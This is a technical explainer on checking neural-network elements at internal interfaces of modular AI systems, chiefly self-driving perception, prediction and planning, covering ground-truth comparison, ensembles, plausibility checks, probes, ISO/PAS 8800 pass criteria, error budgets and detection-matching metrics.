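# Assessing neural-network elements at internal interfaces: performance, uncertainty, plausibility and interpretability

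## What an internal interface is and what can be checked there

Many AI systems consist of several neural networks in a chain, or of neural networks joined to ordinary software. In a self-driving car, one network may locate the objects around the vehicle, another predict how they will move, and another plan a path between them. An *element* is one part of such a system, here usually a neural network with its own input and output. An *internal interface* is a point inside the system where one element passes its output to the next. Engineers can assess an element by examining its output at this interface, not only by observing what the whole system does. They can check how accurate and how uncertain the output is, whether it is physically possible, and which parts of the input it depends on.

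The terms "internal interface" and "element" both appear in driving research. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) refers to the "internal interfaces" of a driving system. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) reports that the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800 applies the term "AI system" to any item or "element" that uses at least one AI model.

### Modular, monolithic and modular end-to-end systems

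Whether a system has such points depends on how its builders put it together. In a *modular* system, they design and train each element separately and then connect them. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the predominant approach to automated driving since the DARPA Grand Challenges, the races for driverless vehicles that began in 2004. Each element has its own objective and its own test, which makes a faulty one comparatively easy to find and replace. However, information is lost between elements. An object detector typically discards candidates below some confidence threshold, so faint evidence of a half-hidden cyclist never reaches the network that predicts motion. Improving an element on its own objective can also fail to improve the driving. For example, a detector may raise its score by finding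 parked cars far from the road, which makes no difference to the vehicle's path.

A *monolithic end-to-end* system is a single network that maps sensor data directly to steering commands or a path. PilotNet, which learned to steer from recordings of human driving, is a well-known early example. Such a network needs no labels for intermediate results and loses no information by thresholding them, but nobody has assigned a meaning to these results. Wang and colleagues point out that the network gives no explicit motion predictions, and without them engineers can hardly judge how it handles a rare situation.

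*Modular end-to-end* systems keep separate elements but train them together, so that the final task shapes all of them. This requires the hand-overs between elements to be differentiable, meaning that the training procedure can compute how a small change in one element's output would change the error of the final path. The procedure then uses this result to adjust every element. A hard threshold blocks the computation, so builders pass learned features across the interface, either instead of a finished object list or alongside it. UniAD, a driving system from 2023, organised detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning around the final plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the field's conceptual turning point. UniAD's elements run largely in sequence, while those of PARA-Drive, a later design, run in parallel from one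 shared set of features.

The label "end-to-end" does not reliably indicate whether a system has internal interfaces. Guan and colleagues call the term overloaded because many influential systems described this way retain maps, object representations or occupancy fields. Ullrich and colleagues found in January 2026 that classical modular systems still dominated on-road deployment, while modular end-to-end designs were emerging at companies such as Tesla and Wayve. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, describes a General Motors design in which the path generator receives decoded object tracks and a map together with learned features. Agarwal expects this structure to allow component-level testing and make it clearer which component caused a fault, but offers no measurements of either.

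### A car approaching a cyclist

Suppose a car's cameras feed a perception network, which outputs a list of tracked objects, each keeping the same identity from one image to the next. A prediction network takes the list and forecasts each object's motion. A planning network takes the forecasts and outputs the car's path. A cyclist is 20.0 m ahead of the car and 2.0 m to its right, riding in the same direction at 5.0 m/s. The table shows the content of each hand-over, with all positions relative to where the car was when the cameras took the images.

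| Hand-over | Content | In the cyclist scene | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception to prediction | List of tracked objects | Cyclist, 20.0 m ahead, 2.0 m right, 5.0 m/s forward | Physical |
| The same point in a modular end-to-end version | Learned features, often one set per object | A few hundred numbers without units | Latent |
| Prediction to planning | Future positions of each object | In 2 s, 30.0 m ahead and 2.0 m right | Physical |
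| The same point in a modular end-to-end version | Learned features of each object's likely motion | Again numbers without units | Latent |
| Planning to vehicle control (final output) | Path of the car | Move 0.5 m to the left before passing | Physical |

A *physical representation* is an intermediate output with real-world units or meaning. An object list is the most compact form. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into cells and gives the probability that each cell is occupied. Wang and colleagues note that a grid represents irregular objects, such as a fallen load, better but loses the identity of individual objects and takes more computation. A *latent representation* consists of learned numbers with no assigned meaning. It can preserve detail that an object list would drop, but it is harder to interpret. Engineers who replace one element may also have to retrain the rest, because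 the numbers follow no common standard.

Many real interfaces fall between the two. Ullrich and colleagues classify those of UniAD as hybrid because the system uses explicit queries, for instance one per object, to extract implicit information from the features. To examine a latent representation, engineers usually need a *readout*, a small network that turns it into a physical one, such as a position in metres. A readout shows that the cyclist's position can be recovered from the features, but the planning network, which works from the same features, may not use it.

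### A retinal scan and a reactor simulation

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that takes three-dimensional scans of the eye and recommends how urgently a patient needs a specialist. A first network draws a tissue map, assigning every point of the scan to one of 15 classes of anatomy, disease or image artefact. A second network receives only the map and outputs diagnoses and a referral. The map is a physical representation that an eye doctor can read. The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 patients. A single network that De Fauw and colleagues trained to go straight from scan to referral had the same error rate, so the readable interface did not measurably reduce accuracy in this task.

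The tissue maps passed between the two networks helped locate a fault when De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on scans from another manufacturer's device. The rate of wrong referrals rose to 46.6%, which alone did not show which network was failing. The maps showed that the first network was labelling the unfamiliar appearance of the scans as additional layers of the retina. Five separately trained copies of that network also produced strongly different maps of the same eye. De Fauw and colleagues retrained only the first network, adding 152 scans from the new device, and the error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of 116 patients. The test set is small, but removing nearly all of the errors by changing only the first network is strong evidence that the fault lay there.

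The element on the far side of an interface need not be a neural network. Engineers who simulate the flow of molten salt in a nuclear reactor cannot afford a grid fine enough to capture every eddy. They give the solver, the program that computes the flow, an *eddy viscosity*, a quantity in pascal-seconds that stands for the mixing caused by turbulence too fine for the grid. Abulawi, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An Invariant Neural-Network Eddy-Viscosity Closure with Iterative Solver Coupling*, trained a network to supply it. For each grid cell the network predicts the energy *k* and the timescale *τ* of the turbulence, and with the fluid's density *ρ* these give the eddy viscosity:

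μ<sub>t</sub> = ρkτ

The solver takes in the new values once per time step. In a simulated 120-second slowdown of the reactor's pumps, the error in flow velocity was 17.7%, compared with 37.6% using the solver's usual formula. At the interface, the eddy viscosity differed from the reference by 12% on average over time. Abulawi and colleagues attribute the remaining velocity error to the solver's coarse grid. The eddy viscosity result gives this explanation some support, though a 12% difference is not negligible.

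Neural turbulence models that do well in isolation have often done badly in use. *Addressing A Posteriori Performance Degradation in Neural Network Subgrid Stress Models* (Wu and Lele, 2025) describes networks that look very promising on stored data and then fail completely inside a running simulation. Wu and Lele interpret this as *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those in its training data. The stored inputs come from a very fine simulation averaged down to a coarser grid, and a real coarse-grid solver produces flow fields with somewhat different statistics. The network's own errors can add to the shift, because they alter the flow that becomes its next input. Abulawi and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by running their network inside the coarse solver and repeatedly retraining it on the resulting flow states, while keeping the reference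 answers fixed.

An *open-loop* test uses recorded data, so the system's decisions do not affect what happens next, whereas in a *closed-loop* test they do. Driving research has the same gap between the two. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 100 practitioners and researchers, separates module-level from system-level testing. Wang and colleagues observe that benchmarks for prediction networks usually assume perfect input from perception, so a network that improves on such a benchmark may not improve the car. An interface check on the connected system examines the element's output for the inputs it actually receives.

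### Why the final output is not enough

A correct final output can hide errors that cancel. Suppose the perception network places the cyclist 3.0 m to the right, which is 1.0 m too far, and the prediction network wrongly shifts cyclists 1.0 m towards the car over two seconds. The forecast then correctly puts the cyclist 2.0 m to the right, and the path is also correct. If the team later corrects the perception error, the forecast becomes wrong by a metre, and the improvement seems to have made the car worse. Joint training can encourage such pairs of errors because it optimises the path and doesn't correct either error separately unless the builders add objectives for the individual elements.

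Chains of language models are a similar case. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) describes a pipeline in which one model proposes an answer, a second solves the task given that proposal, and a third reviews the result. Comparing each stage's output with the correct answer shows whether a later model corrected an earlier mistake or introduced a new one. If the final answer is right, the method records no "error origin" even when the first model was wrong, so that model's error appears only in the flags for the separate stages.

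An error can also stay harmless until conditions change. On an empty road, misplacing a cyclist by a metre may not affect the car's path, because the car has room to spare. With a lorry in the oncoming lane, the same error determines whether the car can pass. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a simulated agent with a noisy internal model of its surroundings. The noise corrupted one variable that the agent's choice of goal depended on. The agent still succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. The outcome depended on whether the corrupted belief flipped at the moments of decision, which the model's total prediction error did not show. A tester who ran only a few of the successful episodes would have found nothing wrong.

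A wrong final result can also look right. In *Well-posedness of neural turbulence closures and tangent dissipation* (2026), flow solvers with two different neural turbulence models converged in 39 and 15 of 50 cases, respectively. Convergence means that the computed flow satisfies the solver's equations to within a set tolerance, and engineers commonly take it as a sign that a run has worked. Yet none of those 54 solutions came within 5% of the reference velocity, because the network had put wrong values into the equations that the solver then solved correctly.

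A plainly wrong final output does not show which element failed. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses an image-captioning system that produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector had wrongly reported a blender, though with fairly low confidence. The language model had then built an odd sentence from the words it received, since blenders do not normally sit. Each component was partly at fault, and none compensated enough for the others. The first component to fail may not be the cause of the final failure, as *SETA* (2026) argues for systems of several AI components. For example, the perception network may misjudge the colour of the cyclist's jacket just before the prediction network makes an unrelated error and predicts that the cyclist will cross the road. Interface measurements narrow the search, and a repair or a deliberate substitution, like the retraining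 in the retinal system, can confirm the result.

### The four checks

Engineers can examine an interface in four main ways, which differ in what they require and whether they remain available once the system is in use.

| Check | What it needs | Question it answers | Works during operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with ground truth | Labels, better sensors or a simulator | How far is the output from the right answer? | Rarely, since the right answer is seldom available in time |
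| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained networks | Do networks trained for the same task agree on this input? | Yes, at the cost of running several networks |
| Plausibility check | Physical rules and, for motion, earlier outputs | Could this output be true? | Yes, usually at little cost |
| Attention visualisation | Access to the network's weights and internal values | Which parts of the input did the network weight most? | Possible, but mainly useful to a person investigating afterwards |

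*Ground truth* is the reference answer that engineers score an output against. For the cyclist, it might come from a person who marks the position in the recorded data, from a more accurate sensor on the test car, or from a simulator, which records the exact position. Despite its name, ground truth can be wrong. Human markings contain mistakes, and the reference for the reactor model is itself a simulation, which Abulawi and colleagues say they did not validate against experiments.

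The second check concerns uncertainty, of which there are two kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. An example is the uncertainty of a perception network trained without any images of cargo bikes when one appears in its input. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. If fog hides a cyclist's front wheel, more training images will not make the wheel visible. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately for the same task and run on the same input. The disagreement among their outputs, called the *spread*, is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If four networks place the cyclist 19.8, 20.1, 20.0 and 20.1 m ahead, the spread is small. Values of 14, 20, 23 and 31 m would suggest an input unlike the training data. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement because all four networks may have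 learned the same mistake.

A *plausibility check* tests whether an output could be true of the physical world, without knowing the right answer. If a network places a cyclist 20.0 m ahead in one image and 35.0 m ahead a tenth of a second later, the cyclist would have had to travel at 150 m/s relative to the car, so at least one of the positions is wrong. A steady reported distance of 23.0 m would pass the check even if it were wrong by three metres.

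Attention is used in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models and many driving systems. A transformer forms each output by combining information from the parts of its input, in proportions set by numbers called *attention weights*. These are usually positive and add up to one for each output. A planning network might place a weight of 0.6 on the cyclist and 0.1 on a parked van. Engineers can draw the weights over the camera image or the object list, although researchers dispute how much such a picture explains the result.

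A *monitor* is a check that runs during operation and raises an alarm. Its *detection rate* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that it flags. If 50 of the perception network's 1,000 outputs are failures, a monitor that flags 40 of the failures and 95 of the 950 sound outputs has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. However, 95 of its 135 alarms are false, because failures are rare.

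Both rates depend on where the engineers set the alarm threshold. Lowering it catches more failures and raises more false alarms. To compare checks without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound case, with ties counting as half:

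AUROC = P(s<sub>failure</sub> > s<sub>sound</sub>) + ½ P(s<sub>failure</sub> = s<sub>sound</sub>)

Here *s* is the risk score, such as the ensemble's spread. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. At 0.9, the failure receives the higher score in about nine of ten such pairs. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, two checks with the same AUROC can differ considerably at the low false alarm rates a car needs to avoid frequent needless braking.

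## Choosing the interfaces and writing pass criteria

Before measuring anything, engineers need a list of the points where one element's output becomes another's input. They can compile it from the system's code and message definitions, recording which element produces each output, which elements read it and its units. The list is often longer than a block diagram suggests. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, uses the example of a road-sign detector. Software first adjusts the camera image and may reject it. The detector then draws boxes around possible signs and labels them. An object database combines the results with information from other sensors, and a decision component reads the database. Because the database has a finite capacity, it has to merge and discard objects, so a sign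 that the detector found can be missing when the decision component reads the database. Testing only the detector's output would not reveal this loss.

Some builders add an interface to have a fixed point for checking. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes one in an open-source driving system. Every planner, whether hand-written rules or a single neural network, publishes its candidate paths in the same message format, labelled with the planner that made them. A separate selector removes candidates that exceed the vehicle's limits, cross impassable map boundaries or break the rules at traffic lights and crosswalks, and then ranks the rest. Version 2.0.0 does not yet launch the selector. Assessors can read the paths in this format even if they can't interpret the planner, but the format doesn't show where the planner's input placed a cyclist.

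Engineers can rarely test every interface thoroughly, so they can choose which ones to focus on by asking how readable each one's output is, how much depends on it and whether a reference exists. The answers for the cyclist example are as follows.

| Interface | Readable? | What depends on it | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list, perception to prediction | Yes | The forecasts and, through them, the path | Human labels, a better sensor or a simulator |
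| Learned features at the same point | Only through a readout | The same | The same, applied to the readout |
| Forecasts, prediction to planning | Yes | The path | The cyclist's recorded motion afterwards |
| Path, planning to vehicle control | Yes | The car's motion | No single right answer |

The object list is the best place to start, since an error there can spread to everything after it and a tester can measure the error in metres. The forecasts come next. Their reference takes little work to obtain because the recording already shows what the cyclist did, although it shows only one path even when the cyclist could reasonably have taken another. Learned features take more work to test because the team first needs a readout.

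### What to log

Testers can use a stored position only if they know when and from where the network measured it. The *timestamp* should give the moment the camera took the image, not the moment the network finished. At 10 m/s, the car carrying the camera travels 1 m in 0.1 s, so a timestamp error of 0.1 s can make a correct position for a parked car look wrong by a metre.

The log also needs the *coordinate frame*, meaning the origin and directions of the axes. If the network measures from the car's rear axle and the reference from its front bumper, two correct distances may differ by more than three metres. The log should also state which point on the object the distance is measured to. A bicycle is about 1.8 m long, so its centre is about 0.9 m farther away than its rear wheel.

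*Confidence* values are most useful if the log includes candidates that fell below the detection threshold. A tester can then tell whether the network missed a half-hidden cyclist entirely or found the cyclist but with a confidence of 0.3, too low to pass the threshold.

Finally, each record should include the *model version* of every element. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2024) points out that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing network for a particular task, changes its weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete. In a modular end-to-end system, training meant to improve planning can also alter perception. The team should keep the raw inputs so that it can run a new version on the same cases.

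### Three ways to read a latent interface

If the perception network passes only learned features to the prediction network, the team can train a readout jointly with the system, fit one afterwards, or redesign the interface to carry a physical representation.

For a jointly trained readout, the builders attach a small decoder head to the features and add its error to the training objective:

L = L<sub>path</sub> + λL<sub>readout</sub>

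Here *L*<sub>path</sub> is the error of the final path, *L*<sub>readout</sub> is the error of the decoded cyclist position, and *λ* sets the weight of the second relative to the first. Training adjusts the features to reduce both errors, which makes them more likely to carry the position in a form the head can decode. The head can also run in the finished car and serve as a monitor. But the builders must decide to include it before training, and they need position labels for much of the training data. If *λ* is too large, the path may also get worse.

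A readout fitted afterwards is usually called a *probe*. The engineers freeze the network, store its features for a set of labelled cases and fit a simple model that predicts the physical quantity. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a recipe. A linear probe estimates the quantity *p* from the vector of features *z*:

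p̂ = w<sup>⊤</sup>z + b

Fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The score is *R*², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, computed on cases not used in the fit. A second probe with one hidden layer can pick up nonlinear relationships. If it scores much higher than the linear probe, the features encode the quantity at least partly in a nonlinear form. As a control, the engineers repeat the procedure with random vectors in place of the features, which should give a score near zero.

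Probes need few resources and leave the system unchanged. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) fitted its probes on 6,000 labelled samples from 547 driving scenes. But a probe may score well because the information was already easy to read from the network's input. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore fitted the same kind of probe to the raw input and reported the difference. Its probes predicted which of 64 grid cells around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. The networks' internal features improved on the raw input, mostly for simple behaviour such as driving straight. In near-collisions, the predictions often formed too late, even in driving networks that scored well overall.

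Redesigning the interface takes the most work, because the team has to retrain the later elements and repeat their tests. It also loses any detail that the new format cannot express. The retinal system described earlier lost no measurable accuracy this way, but its tissue map preserves far more detail than an object list does. In return, if the next element receives only the physical representation, the tester reads that element's exact input.

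*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the driverless-taxi operator Waymo, calls the industry's early chains of many specialised networks "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. It also rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering, because people could hardly understand its decisions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which components exchange learned features and the system also produces objects and road elements, which it uses to validate its output during driving. Waymo gives no measurements of the drawbacks of the first two designs. The compromise gives up the main advantage of a purely physical interface, since a later element can rely on the features and ignore the objects.

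| Option | Labels needed | Main cost | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout trained jointly | For much of the training data | Possible loss of performance on the main task | Moderate, and only before or during training |
| Probe fitted afterwards | Typically thousands of cases | Extra controls to interpret the score | None |
| Physical representation | For training the element that produces it | Lost detail, retraining and retesting | Large |

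A probe is the sensible first step for an existing system. A team designing a new system has good reason to train a readout from the start, particularly if it wants a monitor in the finished product. Redesign makes most sense where a wrong value could cause serious harm and a compact format can hold everything the next element needs.

### Why an accurate readout shows only that information is present

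A readout may recover a position from features even if the next network does not use it. One reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is that the features can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks in a simple synthetic task encoded properties they did not need for it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes the problem to the method, because the probe is separate from the original network and its accuracy does not show what that network does with the information.

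In driving, a model's answers can be much less accurate than the information a probe recovers from its internal features. Winter and colleagues studied vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Probes recovered the car's own speed from the models' internal features with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h. When asked for the speed, the same models were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h on average. A team that tested only the probe would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of the answers.

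A probe can score well even when the features do not contain the property it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment with such features. The probe scored about 50%, the chance level, when the property was unrelated to another one that the features did contain, and its accuracy rose as the two became more correlated in the data. Similarly, a probe might estimate a cyclist's sideways position from where the kerb is, because most cyclists ride close to it, and then fail for one in the middle of the lane, so the test cases should include cyclists in unusual positions. To learn whether the next element uses the position, engineers have to change the features and see whether that element's output changes.

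### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

The main standard for AI in road vehicles is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue before a full International Standard. It covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, but sets no general limit on position error or missed cyclists, because ISO considered the applications too varied and the technology too fast-moving for detailed product requirements. Manufacturers must set and justify their own limits.

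According to Hawkins, the document requires developers to test both the AI components that can run on their own and the integrated AI system. Every test case for a component must have pass/fail criteria. Developers must also plan the steps for combining components into larger ones, and verify the integrated results against the design and the safety requirements. For the car, this could mean testing perception on recorded images, then perception and prediction together, and finally all three networks. Testing at each step would expose errors that cancel each other out, like the pair described earlier.

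Separating the components of a jointly trained system is harder. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 deals with identifying software units within neural-network systems, but it is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. Another annex covers design measures and, in ISO's August 2024 draft, has headings for attention maps and "interpretable latent features".

The road-sign example shows how a team might turn a vehicle-level need into a criterion. Starting from the vehicle's top speed and worst-case braking, Hawkins requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m, and to place them within 1.2 m of their true position. Hawkins also limits false detections. Hawkins then replaces these requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how many false detections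 it makes and how well its boxes fit. The team still has to show that a score of 0.90 guarantees the original limits, including the 1.2 m limit on position error. Hawkins names this step but gives no calculation.

Another weakness of the 95% requirement is that a detector could meet it by finding 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never finding the twentieth, provided each sign appeared for equally long. For the driver, the missed sign is a complete failure. Hawkins notes that the system's designers can specify how many detections the car needs for each sign. A pass criterion should use that count as well as the overall share of frames.

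As of early December 2026, the 2024 text is still the one to use, although ISO has begun work to replace it. ISO's record lists the first edition as published, with the status "to be revised" dated 10 February 2026. In March, ISO abandoned a proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have been another publicly available specification. On 7 October, it registered two projects for full International Standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. Work on a technical report with worked examples began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), a project record from the German standards body.

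Testing inside end-to-end systems seems to be less common than testing the parts of modular ones. In the 2025 survey by Liao and colleagues, 80 of the 100 respondents worked on modular systems, and three-quarters of these tested individual modules. Of the 20 who worked on end-to-end systems, 13 used black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, and 10 used grey-box tests, which have partial access to the inside (respondents could choose both). None reported white-box testing, which has full access. This group was small and mostly from research institutes, and Liao and colleagues recruited respondents through personal contacts and e-mails to GitHub contributors. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but it suggests that partial inspection is fairly common and full inspection rare.

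### An error budget for the cyclist

Neither ISO nor Hawkins gives a position limit for cyclists, so the team has to derive one. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s and starts to react when the perception network reports the cyclist 20.0 m ahead. It takes 0.5 s to process the images and apply the brakes, then slows at 6 m/s². For speed *v*, delay *t* and braking *a*, the stopping distance is:

d<sub>stop</sub> = vt + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 6) = 5.0 + 8.33 = 13.33 m

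The team wants the car to stop at least 5.0 m short of the cyclist. The true distance at the start must then be at least 18.33 m, which leaves

20.0 − 13.33 − 5.0 = 1.67 m

for position error. The network may report the cyclist up to 1.67 m farther away than the truth. Reporting the cyclist too close is less dangerous, but it causes needless braking and needs a limit of its own. So does sideways error, which the team would derive from the clearance the car needs when passing.

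This calculation treats the cyclist as stationary, as they would be after a fall. The cyclist in the example is riding away at 5.0 m/s, which would give the car more room, but a criterion based on that speed would depend on the cyclist continuing to ride. An error above the limit would not necessarily cause a collision. With an error of 3.0 m, the car would stop 3.67 m from the cyclist, which is closer than the intended margin.

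The budget is sensitive to its assumptions. An extra 0.1 s of delay reduces it from 1.67 m to 0.67 m. If a wet road reduces braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 15.0 m to stop and nothing remains for position error. The team would then have to lower the speed or make the car react at a greater distance. The team must also subtract any other errors from the 1.67 m. If the reference position can be wrong by 0.1 m, the measured error should not exceed 1.57 m.

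### How many tests a claim needs

If the network passes every test, its failure rate may still be above zero. Let *p* be the true probability of failure per case. The probability of no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With no failures in 300 cases, the team can claim a failure rate below about 1%. To claim a rate below about 0.1%, it needs 3,000 cases with no failures. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the 1% claim would then need about 470 cases. The team should fix the number of cases in advance, since adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the calculation. The same rule limits what the survey can establish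 about white-box testing. Even if its 20 end-to-end respondents had been a random sample, the fact that none reported white-box testing would be compatible with a true share of about 14%.

Successive video frames are not independent cases. A camera that records ten frames per second and follows a cyclist for ten seconds produces 100 images of the same person, bicycle and street. A network that fails to recognise a cargo bike in one frame will probably fail in most of the others. If a network makes no errors on 3,000 frames from 30 such encounters, counting frames would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%, whereas counting encounters supports only a rate below about 10%. The right figure may lie between the two, but a test without failures cannot show how strongly failures cluster, so the encounter is the safer unit.

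The difference is just as large in real datasets. One of the test sets used by Winter and colleagues has 5,419 samples from 150 scenes, so an error-free result would give a bound of 0.06% by sample and 2% by scene. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) addresses the same dependence when fitting probes by keeping entire driving logs out of the training data. Otherwise, a probe could score well on a test frame because it had been fitted to an almost identical one.

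The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Hawkins deliberately adds difficult images, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting failure rate is not the rate on ordinary roads. A team that also wants to estimate the ordinary rate needs a separate, representative test set. If the team corrects the network after a failure, it needs fresh test cases, because the old ones have influenced the new version.

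For the cyclist, a complete criterion at the interface between perception and prediction could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Daylight, dry road, car at no more than 10 m/s, total delay of no more than 0.5 s |
| Case | One encounter with one cyclist, however many frames it lasts |
| Measurement | Distance from the car's front bumper to the nearest point of the bicycle when the camera took the image |
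| Pass | The network reports the cyclist at 20.0 m or less before the true distance falls below 18.33 m |
| Fail | The report comes later or never |
| Number of cases | 300 independent encounters without a failure |
| Claim if all pass | Failure rate below about 1% in these conditions, with 95% confidence |

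## Comparing interface outputs with ground truth

The most direct way to check an element is to compare its output with the right answer. Automated driving already has standard measures for most physical outputs. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025) describes *bounding boxes*, rectangular blocks drawn around objects, as the usual interface between detection, tracking and prediction. A team can therefore apply the published measures for boxes at that interface. For a latent interface, the team applies them to the output of the readout.

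The team first aligns outputs and references in time and space. It then pairs them, measures the error of each pair and counts any left unpaired. Finally, it breaks the results down by distance, class and driving conditions.

### Aligning times and coordinates

A reference rarely exists for the exact moment of every output. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe a widely used set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Its labels mark objects twice a second, while its cameras take 12 images a second. For an image taken at time *t*, between labels at *t*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub>, a tester can interpolate the reference position *r*:

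r(t) = r<sub>0</sub> + (r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>0</sub>)(t − t<sub>0</sub>)/(t<sub>1</sub> − t<sub>0</sub>)

If the labels put a cyclist 20.0 m from a fixed point at 0 s and 22.5 m from it at 0.5 s, linear interpolation gives a reference distance of 21.0 m for an image taken at 0.2 s. Caesar and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis that two labels a second were enough for interpolation to 10 or 20 a second. Linear interpolation assumes steady motion, so it is less accurate if the cyclist brakes or swerves between labels.

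References often come in map coordinates, while the network reports positions relative to the car. To convert a map position *p*, the tester subtracts the car's own position *c* and rotates the result by the car's heading, written as a rotation matrix *R*:

p<sub>car</sub> = R<sup>⊤</sup>(p − c)

An error in the car's position shifts every object by the same amount, whereas the effect of a heading error grows with distance. A heading error of one degree shifts a cyclist at 20 m sideways by 0.35 m and an object at 50 m by 0.87 m. Parked cars are a useful test because their true positions do not change. If their errors all point the same way, or grow steadily with distance, the team should check the alignment before attributing the errors to the network.

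### Matching outputs to references

Each output may match at most one reference, and each reference at most one output. Without this rule, a network that reported the same cyclist three times would earn three successes. The usual tool is the *Hungarian algorithm*, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. With distance as the cost, it minimises

Σ d(output i, reference m(i))

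where *m*(*i*) is the reference paired with output *i*. The tester also sets a maximum distance, beyond which two items cannot form a pair.

A simpler *greedy* method takes the outputs from most to least confident and matches each to the nearest unmatched reference. The two methods can disagree when objects are close together. Suppose two cyclists ride one behind the other, 20.0 m and 21.0 m ahead, and the network reports them at 20.4 m (high confidence) and 19.2 m (low confidence). With a limit of 1 m, the greedy method pairs the 20.4 m report with the nearer cyclist. This leaves the other report 1.8 m from the remaining cyclist, so the result is one match, one miss and one false detection. The Hungarian algorithm, if set to make as many matches as possible, pairs 19.2 with 20.0 and 20.4 with 21.0, giving two matches. The official nuScenes scoring is greedy, as *Diffusion-Based Particle-DETR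 for BEV Perception* (2023) explains, so results from Hungarian matching are not directly comparable with published nuScenes scores.

After matching, each pair is a *true positive* (TP), each unpaired output a *false positive* (FP), or false detection, and each unpaired reference a *false negative* (FN), or miss. Two ratios follow:

precision = TP/(TP + FP)  recall = TP/(TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the network reports.

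### Objects: average precision and the nuScenes detection score

Suppose the perception network reports the cyclist at (20.6, 2.3) m, and the reference is (20.0, 2.0) m. The error is

d = √(0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.67 m

nuScenes counts matches at four distance limits: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The cyclist is a match at 1, 2 and 4 m. At 0.5 m, the same output produces both a miss and a false detection.

Many other benchmarks match boxes by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the total they cover. A given position error lowers IoU more for narrow objects. Seen from above, a bicycle 1.8 m long and 0.6 m wide covers 1.08 m². With the error above, the two boxes share 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 m² and together cover 1.80 m², which gives an IoU of 0.20. KITTI, an older set of recordings from Karlsruhe, requires 0.5 for a bicycle, so the cyclist would count as missed. For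 a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 m, the same error would give an IoU of 0.57. Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance partly for this reason. When they scored camera-based detectors by IoU, every detector got zero for bicycles, so they could not rank the detectors on that class.

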